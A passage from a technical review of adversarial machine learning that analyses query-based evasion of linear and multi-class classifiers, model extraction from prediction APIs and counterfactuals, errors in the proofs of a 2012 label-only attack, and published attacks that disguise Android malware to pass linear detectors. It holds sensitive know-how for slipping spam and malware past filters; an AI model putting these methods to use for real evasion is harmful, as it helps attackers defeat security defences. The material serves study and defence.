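No algorithm can guarantee a near-minimal disguise for every convex source region with fewer than $\max(D, L)$ queries. With fewer than $D$ queries, all the inputs that the attacker knows to be in the region lie on one hyperplane. The region could be a large ball or a thin sliver around that hyperplane, and no single disguise is near-minimal for both. At least $L$ queries are needed because each answer can at best halve the gap, on a logarithmic scale, between the upper and lower bounds on the minimal cost. Under $\ell_1$ cost, the large ball used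 to prove the bound of $D$ has $2^D$ facets, so the proof doesn't show that a classifier with only a few classes needs $D$ queries.

### Entering a convex region

With many classes, the corner search still works for untargeted evasion because the source region is convex. In targeted evasion, the convex region is the one the attacker wants to enter, and it can intersect the ball without containing any of its corners. For example, the smallest change that moves $(2,1,1)$ into politics has size $13/6$ and alters two features. The only single-feature change that works is adding "vote" five times, so the corner search would return a change more than twice as large as necessary.

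For this case Nelson and colleagues use a randomised algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala. The attacker needs one message that already has the wanted label. For each cost $C$ in a binary search, the algorithm tests whether any input in the target region costs $C$ or less:

1. Collect random samples from a bounded part of the target region. From a known point, the algorithm picks a random direction, moves to a random point along it that still has the wanted label, and repeats. After about $D^3$ such steps, the point is close to a uniformly random one.
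2. If any sample costs $C$ or less, stop. The binary search can try a lower cost.
3. Otherwise, average the samples to find the approximate centre, and cut the region in two there. The cost function shows which side any cheaper inputs must be on, so the algorithm discards the other side. With high probability, at most two-thirds of the volume remains.
4. Repeat with the smaller region. After about $D$ cuts without success, conclude that no input is cheap enough.

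Each cut needs about $D$ samples, so the total is about $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the number of features, so it counts as "efficient" in the theory, but it isn't practical for text. With 61,188 features, $D^5$ is about $10^{24}$, and at a million queries a second the attack would take about 27 billion years.

### Why straight-line distance looks safer than it is

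The corner argument fails under $\ell_2$ cost because the ball is round. Each query that stays inside the source region rules out an exit only in nearby directions. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "nearby" means within about 25 degrees, and in high dimension it takes an enormous number of such cones to cover every direction. If the attacker leaves a gap, the region could have a slice missing there that brings the boundary closer. The longer paper by Nelson and colleagues proves that for general convex source regions the number of queries must be at least

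$$\left( \frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1} \right)^{(D-2)/2}.$$

With 100 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{37}$.

This result gives almost no protection to a multi-class linear classifier. The proof uses a ball as the source region, which has no flat facets, whereas a region of a $K$-class linear classifier has at most $K-1$ facets, one for each rival class. The inputs outside that region form $K-1$ convex regions, one per rival. The randomised algorithm for convex targets also works under $\ell_2$ cost, so an attacker with a message from each class can run it once per rival and keep the lowest-cost result. This takes on the order of $K D^5$ queries, which is impractical but not exponential.

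Reconstructing the facets takes far fewer queries. Near a point where only sale and sport tie for first place, the filter behaves like a two-class linear classifier. Lowd and Meek's line searches there recover the weight difference between the two classes, as long as the changes are too small to reach a third region. The attacker can tell from the label when they do reach one. One region of the newsgroup filter has at most 19 such facets, so recovering them takes about $19 \times 61{,}188 \approx 1.16$ million line searches. The attacker can then compute the smallest change under any of the usual cost functions. Nelson and colleagues point out that efficient reconstruction is enough for evasion. The hard part is finding a point on every facet, because small facets are easy to miss. Xiao and colleagues designed their 2012 algorithm for this many-class setting.

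### Copying the whole model

A copy of the classifier is more useful to an attacker with many messages to send. If he searches for a disguise that changes the message little, he has to repeat the search for each new message, but once he has the classifier's weights, he can disguise every later message without further queries. Copying the classifier may also be less conspicuous, because the queries in the corner search cluster around the message he wants to disguise.

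Copying is fastest when the system returns probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, treat each answer from a logistic regression model as an equation in the unknown weights. With two classes, undoing the logistic function makes the equations linear. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that their attack copied such models with no measured error after 41 queries on average. (A model with 40 features has 41 unknowns, including the constant.)

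With more classes, Tramèr and colleagues describe the equations as non-linear, with no analytic solution. They fit the copy by minimising the usual training loss on the probabilities that the service returned. They tested this on census data with five classes, for both softmax and one-versus-rest regression. For softmax there is in fact a direct solution, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the score gap:

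$$\ln \frac{P(k \mid x)}{P(j \mid x)} = (w_k - w_j)\cdot x + (b_k - b_j).$$

An attacker who sees unrounded probabilities can therefore recover every weight difference in $D+1$ queries, just as he can from raw scores.

Some services also explain their decisions by returning a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received a different label. For a loan applicant, this might be the smallest rise in income that would lead to approval. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) work out how many counterfactuals it takes to copy a two-class linear classifier exactly. Under $\ell_2$ distance, one is enough. The line from the input to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the direction of the weight vector, and the counterfactual itself fixes the constant. Under $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance,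 $D+1$ may be necessary. An $\ell_1$ counterfactual, for instance, may change only the feature with the largest weight, which gives little information about the others. A single counterfactual is still enough for evasion, because it changes the label with the smallest possible change to the input under the distance that the service uses.

*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compares the two kinds of access on seven data sets. In its fitted curves, the copy's error falls as a power of the number of queries when the attacker submits random inputs and sees only labels, but exponentially when each label comes with a counterfactual. Halving the error multiplies the number of queries needed by a fixed factor under a power law, but only adds a fixed number under exponential decay. Random queries are a poor way to use labels, though, since the error in Lowd and Meek's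 binary searches also falls exponentially using only labels.

Even an attacker who can't choose his queries can learn from the labels he observes. Otto and colleagues show that a linear programme can identify all the inputs whose class follows from a given set of labels. Suppose a two-class filter blocks $(2,1,1)$ and accepts $(1,3,1)$. Removing one "price" and adding two "match" got the message through, so the attacker knows without a query that making the same change again gives another accepted message, $(0,5,1)$. With more than two classes, he knows that the new message can't have the first message's label, but it might have a third one.

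Label queries recover a neural network's weights less reliably than a linear classifier's. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) re-examines a claim by Carlini and colleagues that labels are enough to copy a ReLU network in polynomial time. Their attack finds each hidden unit by locating inputs at which the unit switches on or off. Some units almost never switch, so finding them can take exponentially many queries. If a unit never switches, no number of queries can recover its exact weights, although the paper's method can still build the best copy possible from labels.

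## How does the query attack on multi-class linear classifiers work, and do its proofs hold?

The query attack of Xiao and colleagues starts from one input and looks for an input in every other class with low adversarial cost. It changes one feature at a time and uses only the classifier's labels. If the attacker searches every feature finely enough and the feature bounds don't interfere, he finds the input with the minimal adversarial cost in the nearest class. For other classes, the search can stop far above the minimum. The paper's theorems don't rule this out. One of them assumes a situation that can't arise, and another is false.

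Xiao and colleagues presented the attack in May 2012 at PAKDD, a data mining conference. Their attacker knows the features, the limits $L$ and $U$ on each feature, and his own costs, but has no message from any other class. The randomised method for convex targets, described in the previous section, has a guarantee but needs one message with the wanted label and about $D^5$ queries. The 2012 attack needs no such message and far fewer queries, but it has no guarantee of how close it gets to the minimum cost for a chosen class.

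### Searching along one feature

For any class, the altered message that requires the smallest change from the original lies on the boundary of that class's region. Xiao and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If that message were inside the region, the attacker could move it slightly towards the original and keep the label, which would make the change smaller. The attacker can therefore concentrate on finding boundaries.

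The three-word filter from earlier has scores of $3p$ for sale, $2m$ for sport and $v$ for politics. Starting from the message $(2,1,1)$, the attacker lowers "price" from 2 to 0 and sees the label change from sale to sport. He then tries the midpoint, 1, which gives sale. Since the sale region is convex, every value between 1 and 2 must also give sale, so he can ignore that half of the line. The next midpoint, 0.5, gives sport, which rules out everything below 0.5. After trying 0.75 (sale) and 0.625 (sport), he knows the boundary is between 0.625 and 0.75. Its true position is $2/3$. He stops when the interval is shorter than a chosen step $\varepsilon$.

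With more than two classes, the midpoint may have a label that neither end has, in which case the attacker searches both halves. In the earlier one-feature example, classes A, B and C score $0$, $x-1$ and $2x-4$. If he searches from 0 to 10, the ends give A and C. The midpoint, 5, gives C, so he discards the upper half. The next midpoint, 2.5, gives B, so he now has two intervals to search, one containing the boundary at 1 and the other the boundary at 3. He discards an interval only if its two ends have the same label, and by convexity such an interval contains no other class. He can miss a class only if its stretch of the line is shorter than $\varepsilon$.

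The last step of the published pseudocode has an error, because it always records the upper end of the final interval. That works when the attacker raises a feature, because the new label is at the upper end. When he lowers "price", the new label is at the lower end, so the pseudocode would record 0.75, which the filter still labels "sale". If the pseudocode were followed literally, the attack would end with costs of 2 for sport and 5 for politics on this filter, the same as for an attacker who can only add words. Recording the end with the new label fixes the error, and the rest of this section assumes that fix. The error may be only in the printed version, since the paper also came with a Matlab program.

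### Sweeps and restarts

The full attack repeats this search over all the features and from several starting points:

1. Starting from the original message, search every feature in both directions, as far as the feature bounds allow. For each class, keep the cheapest disguise found so far.
2. Take each class's best disguise in turn as a new starting point and search the features from there. If this turns up a cheaper disguise for any class, store it in place of the old one.
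3. Repeat step 2 until $I$ rounds are complete, counting the first sweep as a round.

The first sweep can discover classes that the attacker has never seen an example of. If he raises one word count far enough, the class with the largest weight for that word wins. A topic filter probably has such a word for every topic, such as "hockey" or "orbit". (A class with no such word may still turn up in the middle of a line, or in a later round.)

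The attack uses restarts because a single sweep changes only one feature, while an optimal targeted attack on a classifier with $K$ classes can require changes to up to $K-1$ features.

Xiao and colleagues also save queries by limiting how far each search goes. Let $W$ be the highest cost among the best disguises found so far, one per class. Suppose a search starts from a point with cost $c$, and changing feature $d$ costs $c_d$ per unit. If $d$ still has its original value, changing it by more than $(W-c)/c_d$ brings the total cost above $W$. The resulting disguise couldn't improve on the best one for any class, so the attacker doesn't search that far. He also skips the feature he changed last. If he changed a feature in an earlier round, he allows a longer search back towards its original value, because undoing a change reduces the cost.

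Under this rule, the class with the highest-cost disguise has $c = W$, which leaves no room to search untouched features starting from that disguise. The attacker can improve it only by undoing an earlier change or by starting from another class. This is sensible when the other classes offer a better route, but it limits the search around the disguise that most needs improvement.

### A run on the three-word filter

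Suppose each feature can range from 0 to 10, every change costs 1 per unit, and the steps are so fine that we can ignore them. The searches that cross into a new class are:

| Round | Starting point | Change | Label reached | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2,1,1)$, sale | lower "price" to 2/3 | sport | 4/3 |
| 1 | $(2,1,1)$, sale | raise "match" to 3 | sport | 2 |
| 1 | $(2,1,1)$, sale | raise "vote" to 6 | politics | 5 |
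| 2 | $(2/3,1,1)$, sport | raise "vote" to 2 | politics | 7/3 |

After the first round, the attacker's sport disguise has the minimum possible cost, $4/3$, but his politics disguise costs 5, more than twice the minimum of $13/6$. In the second round he starts from the sport disguise, where sport and sale both score 2, so raising "vote" from 1 to 2 is enough to reach politics. This lowers the total cost of the politics disguise to $4/3 + 1 = 7/3$.

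No later round improves on this. At $(2/3,1,2)$ all three classes score 2. The attacker can reduce his cost by lowering "vote" or by putting back some of the "price" he removed, but either change on its own loses the politics label. To reach the optimum at $(1/3,1/2,1)$, he would have to lower all three features together. The optimum differs from the original message in two features, "price" and "match", and the search never tries changing two features at once.

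The optimum can be reached by single steps. Lowering "price" to $1/3$ gives $(1/3,1,1)$, a sport message that costs $5/3$. Then lowering "match" to $1/2$ gives the optimal politics message, which costs $13/6$. But the attack keeps only the lowest-cost sport message, which costs $4/3$, so it never starts from $(1/3,1,1)$.

The excess here is small, since $7/3$ is about 8% more than $13/6$, but it can be much larger. Suppose the weight of "vote" for politics is $0.01$ instead of 1, and counts can go up to 1,000. The first round finds politics by raising "vote" to 600. The second round starts from $(2/3,1,1)$ and reaches politics with "vote" at 200, for a total cost of about 200. The search stalls there, although deleting both occurrences of "price" and the one "match" would give $(0,0,1)$, which the filter labels "politics", at a cost of only 3. The ratio grows further with smaller weights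 and higher limits, so the attack has no general approximation guarantee, however many rounds it runs.

The attacker could do better with the same kind of access. In the first round, he reached sport by changing "price" by $4/3$ or "match" by 2. These distances are inversely proportional to the weight differences, 3 and 2, so they already give him the slope of that boundary, but the attack doesn't use it. With more line searches he could reconstruct the facets of the politics region, as in the previous section, and a linear programme would then give him $13/6$.

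### How many queries the attack takes

Xiao and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\!\left(\frac{U-L}{\varepsilon}\, D K I\right).$$

A search along one line tests at most about $(U-L)/\varepsilon$ points. Each of the $I$ rounds has up to $K$ starting points, and the attack searches $D$ features from each one, so it tests at most about $IKD(U-L)/\varepsilon$ points in total. For the newsgroup experiment, with limits of 0 and 100, a step of 1 and ten rounds, this bound is about 1.2 billion.

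The first factor is pessimistic, because a line meets each convex region in at most one stretch and so crosses at most $K-1$ boundaries. Locating one boundary takes about $\log_2((U-L)/\varepsilon)$ midpoint queries, or 7 in the newsgroup experiment. The number of queries in a line search therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision, unless the line crosses very many regions. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds about one query per boundary instead of doubling the number of queries.

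The paper uses $\varepsilon$ for two different quantities, the length of this step and the relative excess in the definition of a near-minimal disguise. A step of one word adds at most one word to the cost of a disguise found by changing a single count, which is negligible if the minimum is 50 words but not if it is 2. Nelson and colleagues call the two standards additive and multiplicative optimality, and point out that only the multiplicative one is unaffected by a change of units. They meet the multiplicative standard by running their binary search on the logarithm of the cost. The 2012 search halves the feature interval itself, so a step of $\varepsilon$ doesn't ensure a cost within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum, even on a line that contains the optimum.

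### When one feature is enough

The paper's second theorem supports searching along single features. It states that at least one single-feature change is a minimal-cost disguise for the class it reaches. It assumes that every feature has the same cost per unit and that the region of the original message lies strictly inside the feature bounds.

The assumption about the region can't be true for the classifiers in the paper. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the weight vectors are linearly independent, so each region would extend to infinity if the features were unlimited, for the reason given earlier. When the features are limited, each region therefore always touches the limits. In the three-word filter, for instance, adding "price" to $(2,1,1)$ never changes the label, so the sale region reaches the upper limit on "price" wherever that limit is. The theorem is vacuously true, because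 no classifier meets all its assumptions.

Most of the conclusion still follows from Nelson and colleagues' corner lemma. If we ignore the bounds, the lowest-cost way out of a convex region under weighted $\ell_1$ cost is to change a single feature. If the bounds permit that change, no permitted input outside the region has a lower cost, so the changed input is also a minimal-cost disguise for the class on the other side. This argument doesn't require equal costs, so in that respect it is more general than the original theorem.

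The conclusion can fail when a bound limits the possible changes. As the previous section showed, if the message must contain "price" at least once, no single-feature change reaches sport at the minimal cost. The same is true of politics, where raising "vote" by 5 works, but lowering "price" by 1 and raising "vote" by 2 costs only 3.

Even without bounds, the lemma covers only the nearest class. The attack is supposed to find a near-minimal disguise in every class, but no theorem in the paper shows that the restarts achieve this, and the run above is a counterexample for politics. The paper describes its corollaries as pointing to an efficient way of approximating near-minimal disguises, which is about as much as one can claim for the classes further away.

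### Counting the regions on a random line

Xiao and colleagues also propose a measure of how vulnerable a classifier is to searches along lines. Scale the features so that each runs from 0 to 1, which makes the space of inputs a unit cube, and draw a random line through it. Let $Z$ be the number of regions that the line meets. If the average of $Z$ is small, a typical line reveals few classes, and the paper regards the classifier as more robust. Its third theorem states that

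$$1 < \mathbb{E}[Z] < 1 + \frac{\sqrt2\,(K-1)}{2D}.$$

A unit square cut into two equal rectangles refutes the upper bound. With two features and two classes, the formula gives $1 + \sqrt2/4 \approx 1.35$, but a random line through the square meets 1.5 of the rectangles on average. This follows from a classical result about random lines whose distribution favours no position or direction. If such a line meets a convex shape, the probability that it also meets a smaller convex shape inside is the smaller perimeter divided by the larger. The square has a perimeter of 4 and each rectangle has a perimeter of 3, so the line meets each rectangle with probability $3/4$, and the average number it meets is $3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5$.

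The proof counts crossings incorrectly. It sets $Z$, the number of regions the line meets, equal to the number of points at which the line crosses a facet, including the outer faces of the cube. But a line that meets $Z$ regions makes $Z+1$ crossings. For example, a line that stays in one region crosses the outer surface twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. The proof then omits the factor of 2 needed to convert crossings into areas.

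In higher dimensions the same fact holds with surface areas in place of perimeters. If $S$ is the total area of the boundaries between classes, the surface areas of all the regions add up to $2D + 2S$, because the cube has a surface area of $2D$ and each internal boundary belongs to two regions. Dividing by the surface area of the cube gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = 1 + \frac{S}{D}.$$

The paper's version of this adds $S/(2D)$ to 1, but the correct term is $S/D$. For the square, $S = 1$ and $D = 2$, so the correct value is $1 + 1/2 = 1.5$, as before.

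The paper's limit on $S$ needs more support too. It cites Ball (1986), in *Cube slicing in R^n*, who proved that a flat slice through a unit cube has an area of at most $\sqrt2$, whatever the dimension. (In a square, the longest slice is the diagonal.) Xiao and colleagues multiply this by $K-1$, as if $K$ classes had only $K-1$ boundaries between them. Under their own assumption of linearly independent weights, every pair of classes can share a boundary, which makes $K(K-1)/2$. Ball's theorem limits each boundary separately and doesn't show that their total stays below $\sqrt2(K-1)$. Allowing a full slice for every pair gives a safe bound,

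$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le 1 + \frac{\sqrt2\,K(K-1)}{2D}.$$

For 20 classes and 61,188 features, the corrected value is about 1.004, while the stated bound is about 1.0002. The correction makes little practical difference because a random line almost never meets a second region in either case. For any linear classifier with a fixed number of classes, the average number of regions a random line meets tends to 1 as the number of features grows.

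That shouldn't reassure defenders, because the average has little to do with evasion. Most of the effect comes from how random lines pass through a high-dimensional cube. With 61,188 features, the average line runs for a length of only about 0.005 inside the cube, although each edge has length 1, so it leaves before it can reach another region. The attacker in the paper starts from his own message instead of drawing random lines, and searches parallel to an axis, where he can cross the full width of the cube.

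The measure also doesn't depend on where the boundary is relative to the inputs. Suppose a vertical line at 0.5 divides the unit square and the attacker's input is at $(0.9, 0.5)$. He has to move it by 0.4 to reach the boundary. If we shift the boundary to 0.85, he has to move it by only 0.05, but the boundary has the same length and $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is still 1.5.

### Training against random lines

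Xiao and colleagues suggest training a classifier to minimise both the usual training error and the ratio of areas in their proof. Since the area of the cube is fixed, minimising the ratio amounts to penalising the total area of the boundaries between classes. They didn't train such a classifier or test whether it resists their attack.

Varshney and Willsky (2010) had already used a closely related method in *Classification Using Geometric Level Sets*. They trained non-linear classifiers with a penalty on the surface area of the decision boundary. The penalty discourages boundaries that fold around individual training examples, because folding adds a lot of surface area. They report results on benchmark data sets competitive with established methods, but they studied ordinary classification, so their results are not evidence about evasion.

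A linear classifier has no folds to remove, so the penalty can only tilt or move its boundaries, and neither effect is obviously useful. The shortest lines through the centre of a square are parallel to a side, and a classifier with such a boundary relies on only one feature, whereas Demontis and colleagues recommend spreading the weights evenly over many features. The penalty can also shrink a boundary by pushing it towards a corner of the cube. This reduces one class to a small region, where messages may be very close to the boundary. Minimising the training error would limit these changes to some extent, but the penalty itself does not keep boundaries away from the data.

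### Disguising an advertisement and a face

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers they trained with LIBLINEAR. The first sorted messages by newsgroup, and the attacker wanted to disguise a message from "misc.forsale" as one from each of the 19 other groups. The second recognized faces, and the attacker wanted it to mistake a photograph of one woman, treated as a suspect, for each of nine others. The photographs came from a set of Japanese women's faces with seven expressions. Xiao and colleagues described each photograph by 100 principal components, which are weighted combinations of pixels chosen to capture most of the variation between images.

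Changing any feature by 1 cost 1. Since the experimenters knew the weights, they could also solve the linear programme for each class and compare the attack with the true optimum. They report the average excess,

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k \ne f(x)} \left( \frac{C_k}{\mathrm{MAC}(k,x)} - 1 \right),$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of the disguise found for class $k$ and the sum leaves out the original class.

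| | 20 Newsgroups | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 20 | 10 |
| Features | 61,188 | 100 |
| Training examples | 7,505 | 210 |
| Limits on each feature | 0 and 100 | −100,000 and 100,000 |
| Step | 1 | 1 |
| Planned rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Most queries allowed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average excess cost | 0.79 | 0.51 |

The disguises therefore required changes 79% larger than the minimum on average for text, and 51% larger for faces. In the three-word filter, the average excess was about 4%, with none for sport and 8% for politics. The number of changes for text was still modest, since Xiao and colleagues plotted it on a scale that ends at 50 changed words. A spammer who can tolerate a few dozen stray words may not mind the excess.

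Some of the newsgroup excess probably comes from the query limit. The attacker needs at least one query per word to see whether adding that word changes the label, so 10,000 queries cover at most 16% of the vocabulary, even in the first round. The paper doesn't describe which words the attack tried before the queries ran out. If the best word for a class was among the other 84%, the attack could not find it. The attack still found usable disguises, which suggests that many words work for each topic. Xiao and colleagues remark that an experienced attacker could save queries by using knowledge of the subject. Here, the obvious way is to try words like "baseball" first.

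The face experiment had fewer features but much wider limits. From a typical value, finding a boundary in one direction takes about 18 queries, so a sweep over 100 components in both directions may take up to 3,600 if each search crosses one boundary. Ten full rounds would take 82 sweeps, one from the original photograph and nine from each of the nine disguises. Later sweeps are shorter because the search distance is limited, but 10,000 queries would cover only a few of them. Neither result shows how well the attack would do if it ran to completion, and the stalling in the three-word filter suggests that more queries alone might not bring the excess to zero.

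Rounding may also account for part of the excess on text. The linear programme can use fractions of a word, whereas the paper interprets the cost of a disguise as the number of words changed. In the three-word filter, the minimum cost of a disguise for sport is 2 with whole words and $4/3$ with fractions, an excess of 50%.

Both target classifiers labelled all their training examples correctly, but the paper doesn't report their accuracy on new examples. Xiao and colleagues trained on 7,505 documents from 20 Newsgroups. *An end-to-end Neural Network Framework for Text Clustering* (2019) describes the usual split as 11,300 documents for training and 7,500 for testing, so they may have trained on the part that others keep for testing. The smaller training set doesn't invalidate the attack, which works on any fixed weights, but a classifier trained on more data could have different minimal costs.

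The scikit-learn documentation warns that classifiers easily overfit to incidental features of 20 Newsgroups, such as message headers, and that high scores on this data may not carry over to documents from another period. If the target classifier relied on such features, adding a name or address common in one newsgroup may have been an unusually small change that could evade it. Evading a filter trained on varied mail could take larger changes, or smaller ones if the filter's score gaps are smaller.

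In the face experiment, Xiao and colleagues show the disguised images and observe that many still look like the suspect to a human, but they don't report a test with human viewers. A change that is small in principal components may not look small, since one component can affect every pixel. The pictures support the claim that a face can keep much of its appearance while the classifier assigns it to another person, but they don't show how often this happens. Neither experiment included a defence.

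### Later label-only attacks

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. Ten years later, Su and colleagues wrote that adversarial research had paid little attention to support vector machines compared with neural networks. Their formulas require the classifier's weights, so they don't extend the label-only search.

Work on label-only attacks has continued, mostly against neural networks that classify images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers an attacker who sees only the top label and accepts any wrong class. The attack searches a discrete set of directions for the one in which the decision boundary is closest. This resembles the first sweep of the 2012 attack, except that a direction may change many pixels instead of a single feature.

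*GuidedRay* (2026) studies the targeted version, with a fixed budget of queries and a limit on the size of the change. Its attacker starts with at least one image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. Xiao and colleagues' attacker starts without such an example, but this restriction may be stricter than necessary, because a spammer who wants his message to pass as lifestyle mail can copy a recipe from a website and check its label with one query.

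Xiao and colleagues wrote that the next step was to extend their method to classifiers with non-linear boundaries. Its binary search would need a new justification for these classifiers, because without convex regions the attacker could discard a stretch of the line that contains the class he is looking for.

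## Can the computed change be made in a real message or program?

The computed change can often be made in a real message or program, but it usually takes more effort than one would estimate from the weights alone. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate an altered feature vector, but he has to send a readable message or a working program. The best evidence comes from Android malware, where researchers have modified real malicious apps and got most of them past linear detectors.

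### Vectors that no object has

A feature extractor, the program that computes the vector, usually cannot be run in reverse. Messages with the same words in a different order share one vector, so the attacker can choose the most readable of them. Some vectors, such as those with fractional or negative counts, match no message. Features can also depend on one another. If a filter counts both "not good" and "good", no message has one "not good" and zero "good". If the filter divides the counts by the length of the message, adding one word slightly lowers the features of all the other words.

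For example, suppose that a malicious app makes money by sending text messages to expensive numbers. A linear detector flags any app with a score above zero. It has a constant of −3 and four features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent (the weights are invented):

- the app calls the function that sends texts (weight 1);
- the app uses the permission to send texts, which the extractor infers from that call (weight 4);
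- the app contains a certain advertising library (weight −3);
- the app asks for the user's location, as every app with that library must (weight 0.5).

| Vector | Score | What has this vector |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0,0)$ | 2 | the original app |
| $(1,0,0,0)$ | −2 | nothing, because the call implies the permission |
| $(0,0,0,0)$ | −3 | an app that can't send texts |
| $(1,1,1,0)$ | −1 | nothing, because the library needs the location |
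| $(1,1,1,1)$ | −0.5 | a working malicious app that evades the detector |

Mathematically, changing one feature is enough to evade the detector, but neither of the two feature vectors that do this corresponds to a real app. The attacker therefore has to change two features, and the second change moves the app's score back toward detection. If the location request had a weight above 1, the detector would still flag the app.

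Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unwanted changes side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and the attacker often can't predict them exactly. With more than two classes, they can also make a targeted attack fail by giving a third class the highest score.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real object can evade the classifier only if some permitted vector does. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore a lower bound for real attacks, provided that the cost function reflects the attacker's actual costs. Conversely, they show that an evading vector guarantees a real attack if the attacker can change every feature by any amount without affecting the others, because he can then build the vector one feature at a time. This condition roughly holds for pixels, but the example above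 shows how it fails for programs.

### Swapping one word for another

The usual cost functions can also make evasion look too expensive. Replacing "money" with "cash" has an $\ell_1$ cost of 2, although the message still means the same thing. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, give each feature $i$ a set $F_i$ of features that can stand in for it, and use the cost

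$$a(x', x) = \sum_i \ \min_{j \in F_i:\ x'_j \ne x_j} c_i\, |x'_j - x_i|.$$

The minimum picks out a changed feature that serves the same purpose as feature $i$. If nothing in $F_i$ has changed, the term is zero. Suppose that "money" and "cash" can replace each other and every $c_i$ is 1. Deleting "money" has a cost of 1, but swapping it for "cash" has a cost of 0. A cost of 0 is somewhat too low when the substitute is an odd misspelling, which may put readers off.

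Such swaps are especially useful if the filter ignores the substitute. Developers often drop features that seem to add little, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If "money" adds 3 to the spam score and "cash" adds 2.5, replacing "money" with "cash" lowers the score by 0.5. If the developer removes "cash" and the weight of "money" stays the same, the swap lowers the score by 3.

Li and Vorobeychik tested this on two collections of e-mail and one of web advertisements. They trained four kinds of classifier, including a linear support vector machine, on the features whose frequency differed most between the two classes. A simulated attacker then modified the malicious test examples using a version of Lowd and Meek's label-query method, with limits on the number of queries and the size of the changes.

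| Data | Training examples | Test examples | Features available | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mail | 3,172 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5 to 1,000 |
| Ling-spam e-mail | 1,158 | 289 | 1,000 | 5 to 500 |
| Web advertisements | 476 | 119 | 200 | 5 to 200 |

On the Enron data, the lowest error tended to require more features with an attacker than without one. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error. Letting the attacker replace a word with one that differed by up to two letters increased the error, and larger sets of substitutes increased it further.

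The two-letter rule is a crude measure of meaning. It would probably treat "price" and "prize" as equivalent but not "money" and "cash", so the experiment gives better evidence about misspellings than about synonyms.

One simple remedy is to replace each group of interchangeable words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. Swapping one word in the group for another then leaves the feature unchanged. On the Enron data in Li and Vorobeychik's tests, this often beat two methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-spam.

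Keeping more features can't protect against words that did not exist when the filter was trained. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how quickly new strings appear in Android apps and found that 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year. A detector with a fixed vocabulary has no features for these strings.

### Working apps against linear detectors

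Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack:

- The attacker can use only the kinds of change available to him, such as adding code but not deleting it.
- The altered object must keep its meaning or function.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

They tested whether an attacker could meet these conditions against DREBIN, a linear support vector machine whose binary features record which permissions, function calls, network addresses and other components an app contains. Binary features are typical of spam filters and many malware detectors, according to *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018). They also targeted Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN with more evenly spread weights.

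The data set had 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Two-thirds of the apps were for training. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, and Sec-SVM detected 4,108. The attacker knew the weights and inserted pieces of benign apps into malicious apps in such a way that the inserted pieces never run. The aim was either to move the malicious app just past the decision boundary or to give it a score typical of benign apps.

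| Detector | Attacker's aim | Modified apps built | Built apps that evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | just past the boundary | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | typical benign score | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | just past the boundary | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | typical benign score | 73.3% | 100% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failed builds to bugs in a research tool and leave them out of the success rate. Counting them as failed attacks gives success rates of 73% to 90%. Building a modified app usually took less than 100 seconds.

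An attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade DREBIN, but the resulting apps looked much the same. This is probably because one piece of borrowed code brings many features with it, so doubling the number of features need not double the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's protection.

In early trials, the inserted code made the modified apps ask for too many permissions, which could look suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues then allowed each inserted piece of code to add at most one new permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous. Most of the modified apps stayed within the normal range for benign apps on general measures of an app's make-up.

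It is less certain that the modified apps still worked properly. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started them on an emulator. To preserve the original behaviour, they relied on the inserted code never running. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that such checks overstate success, because an app can start normally and fail later. They also found that inserting large pieces of code often prevents an app from being rebuilt.

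Their own attack makes smaller changes, and they compare each modified app's execution logs and function calls with the original's. They report high evasion rates against four detectors, and about half as many detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. If they are right, the 2019 success rates were too high, but evasion is still a threat.

### Linear and neural detectors compared

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning tested linear and neural detectors under the same rules, and *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports the results. Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested the detectors on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector could raise false alarms on at most 1% of benign apps.

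In the feature-level attack, the attacker edited the vectors directly and could see the detector's confidence scores. In the program-level attack, the attacker modified the apps themselves without knowing the model or its features, and could alter at most 100 features. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps detected.

| Detector | Type | No attack | 25 features | 100 features | Program-level attack |
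|---|---|---|---|---|---|
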